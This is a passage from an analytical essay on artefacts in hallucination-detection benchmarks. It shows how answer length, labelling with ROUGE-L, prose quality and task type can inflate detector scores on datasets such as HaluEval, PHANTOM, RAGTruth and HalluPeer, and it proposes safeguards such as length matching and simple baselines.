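$$\text{unfiltered score} = k \times \text{score on kept items} + (1-k) \times \text{score on removed items},$$

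where $k$ is the share of items kept. In the example, $k$ is 0.2. B scores 40% on the kept items and 90% on the removed ones, which gives 80%, and C scores 70% on both, which gives 70%. A sample of 400 removed items would be enough to estimate each unfiltered score to within about four points. TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions served a similar purpose.

The unfiltered scores may be too close together to separate the best models, which is often why the designer filtered the test. Readers therefore need both sets of scores. If one model leads on the unfiltered test and another leads on the filtered test, the filtered ranking depends on which model's errors the designer selected.

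Designers can also choose items that separate strong models from weak ones, instead of items that a particular model gets wrong. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests such a method on six existing benchmarks. On five of them, the selected items ranked the models in the same order as the full benchmark. On the sixth, GPQA, the agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. A smaller, more discriminating test can therefore preserve the ranking. But a method that selects for differences between strong and weak models may discard items on which a generally weaker model knows more.

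## Length, style and the difference from natural errors

A false answer can be hard for a chatbot to recognise and still differ from right answers in an obvious way, such as length. In HaluEval's question-answering set, false answers average 66 characters and right ones average 14. According to *Chainpoll*, 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the false ones do.

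A program could therefore use only length, flagging every answer of 25 characters or more. It would catch 95% of the false answers and pass 90% of the right ones, so on a set with equal numbers of each, it would be right 92.5% of the time. That is higher than ChatGPT's 62.59% and GPT-4.1's 82.98%. Chundru and Biswas's trained classifier did better, at 96.7%, but length alone could explain most of its lead over guessing.

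The Zilpo Road item is unusual because its two answers, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", both have 15 characters, so the program would pass both. A false answer of average length would be more like "Drivers can reach the road from U.S. Highway 70, the Midland Trail", which has 66 characters.

The average gap is 52 characters, or nearly nine words at six characters each (including the space), so ChatGPT must often have exceeded its limit of about five extra words.

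These figures come from *Chainpoll*, by Robert Friel and Atindriyo Sanyal of Galileo, a company that offers hallucination detection. They cited the figures to explain why they had left HaluEval out of a test suite on which their own method came first. They also mistakenly describe the right answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, when HaluEval took them from HotpotQA. Neither the conflict of interest nor the mistake casts much doubt on the lengths, which anyone can count in HaluEval's public files. But the mistake affects the explanation. If ChatGPT had written both kinds of answer, the request for a falsehood would probably be the cause of the extra length. Since it wrote only the false ones, some of the gap may exist just because ChatGPT writes longer answers than the terse ones in HotpotQA.

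The artefact inflates the scores of trained detectors, which learn from labelled answers, far more than those of prompted chatbots. So a test set that is hard for a chatbot can still be easy for a detector that only measures answer length.

### Why the judge couldn't close the gap

HaluEval's filter could do little to reduce the length of the false answers because ChatGPT compared each one only with another false answer. The same model had written both under the same instruction, so both were usually long.

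Even a judge that always chose the shorter candidate would have made little difference. If 5% of candidates had fewer than 25 characters, and the two candidates for each question were independent, about 10% of the chosen answers would be that short. The cutoff would still be right about 90% of the time, or about 75% with ten candidates per question.

To remove a difference between false and right answers, a filter has to compare the two, as SWAG's did.

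### A similar gap in financial questions

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, found a similar gap in PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Across 15,443 pairs, the false answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The model Llama 3.3 70B wrote both kinds of answer, so the gap can't come from comparing an answer key with a chatbot's prose.

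About three quarters of the false answers have more than 55 words and about three quarters of the faithful ones have fewer, so a 55-word cutoff would classify roughly 75% of answers correctly. No false answer has fewer than 28 words, while the median faithful answer has 25. A program that accepted every answer under 28 words would therefore pass more than half of the faithful answers and none of the false ones.

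PHANTOM's false answers also share less wording with the filings. In the median false answer, 34% of the three-word sequences also appear in the source text, compared with 55% in the median faithful answer. Chen, Zhu and Wang then had a model write new false answers in nine assigned categories, many of them by editing the correct answer. This reduced the difference to about five percentage points, with averages of 27% for false answers and 32% for faithful ones.

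The type of error also affected length. New answers with a wrong number or name averaged about 50 words, while those written in PHANTOM's original, open-ended style averaged nearly 90. A designer can therefore make false answers stand out less by asking for small edits.

Small edits don't necessarily make a test harder. A prompted detector missed only 6.8% of the number errors and 17.6% of the wrong names, compared with 46.8% of the open-ended errors. An altered figure is easy to find when the source text gives the correct one. A separate check had already rejected a third of the open-ended attempts because they weren't false, so some of the open-ended answers the detector missed may also have been true.

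### Natural errors are longer too

One could defend HaluEval by arguing that length is a legitimate clue because models' natural errors also tend to be long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) supports this. In its experiment, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three existing datasets, and GPT-4o mini compared their answers with the gold answers.

The researchers used answer length as a detector and measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models had a few examples of the expected answer format, the results averaged over the three datasets were:

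| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Eigenscore measures how consistent a model's internal states are across several answers, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. For Mistral, average length did better than Eigenscore and nearly as well as semantic entropy. Eigenscore may partly measure length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

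Refusals could have inflated these results, because the experiment counted them as hallucinations and an apology is longer than a name or a date. On two of the datasets, they made up more than a quarter of the Llama answers counted as hallucinations. But Mistral rarely refused, doing so only 11 times in 3,842 on the trivia questions, and the length of a single answer still predicted hallucination there with an AUROC of 0.729. When answers are short, natural errors do seem to be longer than correct answers, perhaps because a model adds detail to support a wrong answer, or because one mistake leads to another.

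Even so, length is a much weaker clue in natural errors than in HaluEval. *Chainpoll*'s percentages imply that a random false answer in HaluEval is longer than a random right one at least 85.5% of the time, compared with 67% to 69% for these natural errors. If the lengths of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.69 would mean that the best length cutoff classified about 64% of answers correctly on a balanced set, whereas a cutoff in HaluEval classifies 92.5% correctly. A detector that learned from HaluEval how much to rely on length would rely on it far too heavily elsewhere.

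### How labels can create a length artefact

A dataset of natural answers can also acquire a length artefact from its labels. Many researchers have labelled answers automatically with ROUGE-L, a score for the wording that an answer shares with the gold answer, in the same order. They count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. When the gold answer is a single word and a correct answer of $n$ words contains it once, the score is

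$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

This score falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words. In one example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the gold answer is "1813". A model replied that Jane Austen wrote the novel and that it came out in 1813. The reply matches the gold answer, but its original 12-word wording scores only 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination.

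The choice of labelling rule can have a large effect on a whole dataset. When Mistral answered questions from Google searches without seeing any examples, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers correct, while GPT-4o mini marked 39.0% correct. Across the three datasets, answer length predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.91 under ROUGE-L's labels but 0.64 under GPT-4o mini's. Most of the apparent link between length and error therefore came from labelling with ROUGE-L.

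### Style and the age of the errors

Detectors can also respond to how well a text reads. Friel and Sanyal found an example in SummEval, a collection of news summaries from 24 models that were already outdated in 2023. GPTScore, which rates a text by how predictable its wording is to a language model, had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings of faithfulness, slightly higher than that of Friel and Sanyal's own method.

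Friel and Sanyal traced GPTScore's earlier success to a few very weak models, whose almost incoherent summaries contained many of the errors. A modern model assigns low probability to such wording, so GPTScore had been detecting bad prose. On Friel and Sanyal's own test suite, which consists mainly of ChatGPT's answers, GPTScore's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The errors in both collections are natural, so natural errors can also mislead if they come from the wrong models. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of SummEval's summaries but in 3% of those that ChatGPT wrote from the same articles. ChatGPT's errors may also be of a different kind. HaluEval's false answers date from 2023 too, so they may differ from a current model's mistakes because of their age as well as because they are synthetic.

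### Errors in real conversations

Friel and Sanyal rejected HaluEval partly because they expected that success on its false answers wouldn't carry over to natural ones. The length artefact makes this plausible, but they didn't test it. Belikova and Rykov's warning about synthetic errors isn't based on a direct comparison of detectors either.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue that even natural answers to questions chosen by researchers are a poor substitute for real use. Such questions tend to be simpler and more alike than those users ask. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, comes from a collection of a million conversations people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023.

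The conversations were limited to English ones with exactly two questions and two responses, and unsafe ones were removed. The rest were grouped by topic, topics such as stories and computer code were dropped, and 400 typical conversations were drawn from the remaining groups. People labelled all 800 responses and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%). The rate reached 60% for questions about mathematics and for those about dates and times.

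AuthenHallu's responses average 134 tokens, roughly 100 words, so an error is often one claim in an otherwise sound text. HaluEval's false answers to questions are far shorter. The two datasets also define hallucination differently. In one AuthenHallu example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what they are instead. Ren and colleagues label this a hallucination because it conflicts with the request, although the description may be true. Such conflicts make up 85 of AuthenHallu's 251 hallucinations, so a stricter definition could lower the hallucination rate considerably.

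Six open models then tried to detect the hallucinations. The share they caught ranged from 28% for Mistral 7B to 72% for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3-32B had the best F1, at 63.9%, while flagging every response would have scored 47.8%. Ren and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of annotators in the same way, and the average F1 was 73.8%, only about ten points above the best model's.

These results show that errors in real conversations are hard to detect, but not that synthetic tests exaggerate a detector's ability. Showing that would require testing the same detectors on both kinds of error under the same conditions, and AuthenHallu's main experiments include no synthetic set. A rough comparison is possible for Qwen3-32B, which caught 65% of AuthenHallu's hallucinations and passed 83% of the sound responses, an average of 74%. In Liu and colleagues' tests on HaluEval, it was right 78% to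 81% of the time. The gap is small and could be due to the passage the model was given in HaluEval.

### Detectors that fail on new data

Some detectors use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of judging the text itself. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested several such detectors on RAGTruth's natural errors.

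ReDeEP, one of the leading methods, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 on RAGTruth for answers from Llama 2 7B. RAGTruth has three types of task: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task but in only about half of its other responses. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every response to the structured-data task and passes everything else, and it had an AUROC of 0.71.

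Within a single task, ReDeEP did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Most of its apparent success could therefore come from detecting the task.

The researchers also trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. The detectors' overall AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, so none did much better than guessing. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth also gave poor results.

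This is strong evidence against assuming that a detector will work on new data, but it doesn't show that synthetic errors cause the failure. RAGTruth's errors are natural, and the detectors still learned a shortcut from them. A detector that does well on HaluEval and badly in use may have failed because HaluEval's errors are synthetic or because the data in use are new.

### Training on synthetic errors, testing on real ones

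The best evidence in favour of synthetic errors comes from Lin and colleagues' HalluPeer, in which a model inserts errors into people's reviews of scientific papers. They trained detectors on errors written by Qwen3-32B, then tested them on errors written by Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. On whole NeurIPS 2024 reviews, the best detector's F1 was 89.8% for Qwen's errors, 87.8% for Mistral's and 91.7% for Llama's. Across all the tests, switching from Qwen's errors to another model's changed F1 by at most about two points.

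The detector evidently hadn't just learned Qwen's style. But the three generators used the same error types and instructions, and each rewrote single sentences in human-written reviews. The detector might have learned to spot a machine-written sentence among human ones, which would still work with a different generator.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested their detectors on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with no inserted errors. Two experts compared the reviews with the papers and found errors in 20 reviews. At least some natural errors look just like synthetic ones. In a separate set of real reviews, one reviewer asked why a threshold was 0.5 and not 0.7, although the paper had set it at 0.2. Another wrote that a system used the model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, a mistake much like replacing Highway 60 with Highway 70.

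The table counts reviews, not single errors. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that really contained an error.

| Detector | Reviews with errors caught (of 20) | Sound reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 20 | 252 | 7% |
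| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HalluPeer | 16 | 264 | 6% |

The trained Qwen3-32B caught every review with an error, but it also flagged 22.1% of the sound ones. Of the 272 reviews it flagged, only 20 contained an error. If $\pi$ is the share of reviews with errors, $R$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $F$ its false-alarm rate, precision is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

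With $\pi$ at 1.7%, this gives a precision of about 7%. On a balanced test, where $\pi$ is 50%, the same detector's precision would be 82%. Synthetic test sets usually contain about as many false texts as true ones, so a detector can score well on them even if most of its alarms would be wrong in ordinary use.

A second check gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues ran a trained detector on 13,803 real reviews and examined 200 of the passages it flagged. They confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors. Some false alarms came from reviewers who had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

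A detector with 7% precision can still be useful for screening. An editor who wanted to find all 20 faulty reviews could read the 272 it flagged instead of all 1,161. But Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, found 17 of them with three false alarms, so most editors would probably prefer it.

Training on synthetic errors helped with real ones, but less than with synthetic ones. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on synthetic NeurIPS errors from 63% to 86%. On the real reviews, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty reviews caught and the share of sound reviews passed) rose from 83% to 89%. Most of this gain came from fewer false alarms, because the untrained model had already caught 19 of the 20 faulty reviews.

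That high starting point suggests the real errors were easier to detect than the synthetic ones. The experts may have noticed mainly the obvious errors, in which case some of the detectors' false alarms could be errors that people missed. Twenty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. A detector that caught only 86% of such reviews would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. These were also reviewers' mistakes, and a language model's natural errors may be different.

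### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to match the lengths of true and false answers, as MedHallu does. PHANTOM shows that having one model write both kinds of answer isn't enough. Designers also have to check the lengths afterwards, because the generator may not keep to the length limit.

Selecting answers of similar length can sometimes fix an existing test. About 500 of HaluEval's 10,000 false answers to questions have fewer than 25 characters. Pairing them with 500 right answers of similar length would be enough to measure a detector's accuracy to within about three points. The short false answers may not be typical of the rest, but a large drop in a trained classifier's score would show how much the classifier had depended on length.

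Matching also removes the modest link between length and error in natural answers. A matched test may therefore slightly underrate a detector that makes sensible use of length, but this is a much smaller problem than rewarding a detector that uses only length.

Length is only one artefact, so designers should also publish the scores of simple baselines, such as a character count and a classifier that sees only the answers. A detector's score is most informative when compared with these. If the best answer-only baseline gets 92.5% and a new detector gets 95%, the detector's evidence-checking may have added only 2.5 points. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend similar comparisons for natural data, where they would have revealed the importance of RAGTruth's task types. A low baseline score doesn't prove that a dataset has no artefacts, though, because a baseline finds only the clues it can use.

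A test of trained detectors should include errors from generators that didn't contribute to the training data. HalluPeer shows that this is practical, but a stricter test would also change the instructions and source texts. Dubanowska and colleagues advise training or tuning on one dataset and testing on another, even for methods that need no training in the usual sense. When they tested ReDeEP on the Dolly dataset, its AUROC was 0.50 with settings tuned on another dataset, RAGTruth, and 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly. Belikova and Rykov note that more task-specific training often raises a detector's scores on familiar data but makes it work less well on other data, so testing on a second dataset is most important for heavily trained detectors with high scores.

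None of these checks replaces a test on natural errors. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes both a natural and a synthetic test for models that turn a written planning problem into equations and computer code. Its suite has 484 correct solutions, 1,266 with inserted errors, such as "exactly two" changed to "at most two", and 6,292 expert-labelled solutions that language models wrote in the normal way. The correct solutions measure false alarms, the inserted errors show whether a detector can find a known fault, and the models' own solutions show whether it works on natural ones. A detector made of several cooperating agents did better than a single agent on all three parts. This is slight evidence that rankings on synthetic errors can carry over to natural ones, since only two detectors were compared.

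The work needed to build a natural test depends mostly on how common the errors are. If a detector catches around 80% of errors, a designer needs about 250 errors to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. At AuthenHallu's error rate, that means labelling 800 responses, the number Ren and colleagues labelled. At the rate in the NeurIPS reviews, it would mean reading about 14,500 reviews alongside the papers. A designer who can't check that many could collect natural errors where they are more common, such as in answers to mathematics questions, but the results would then apply mainly to questions of that kind.
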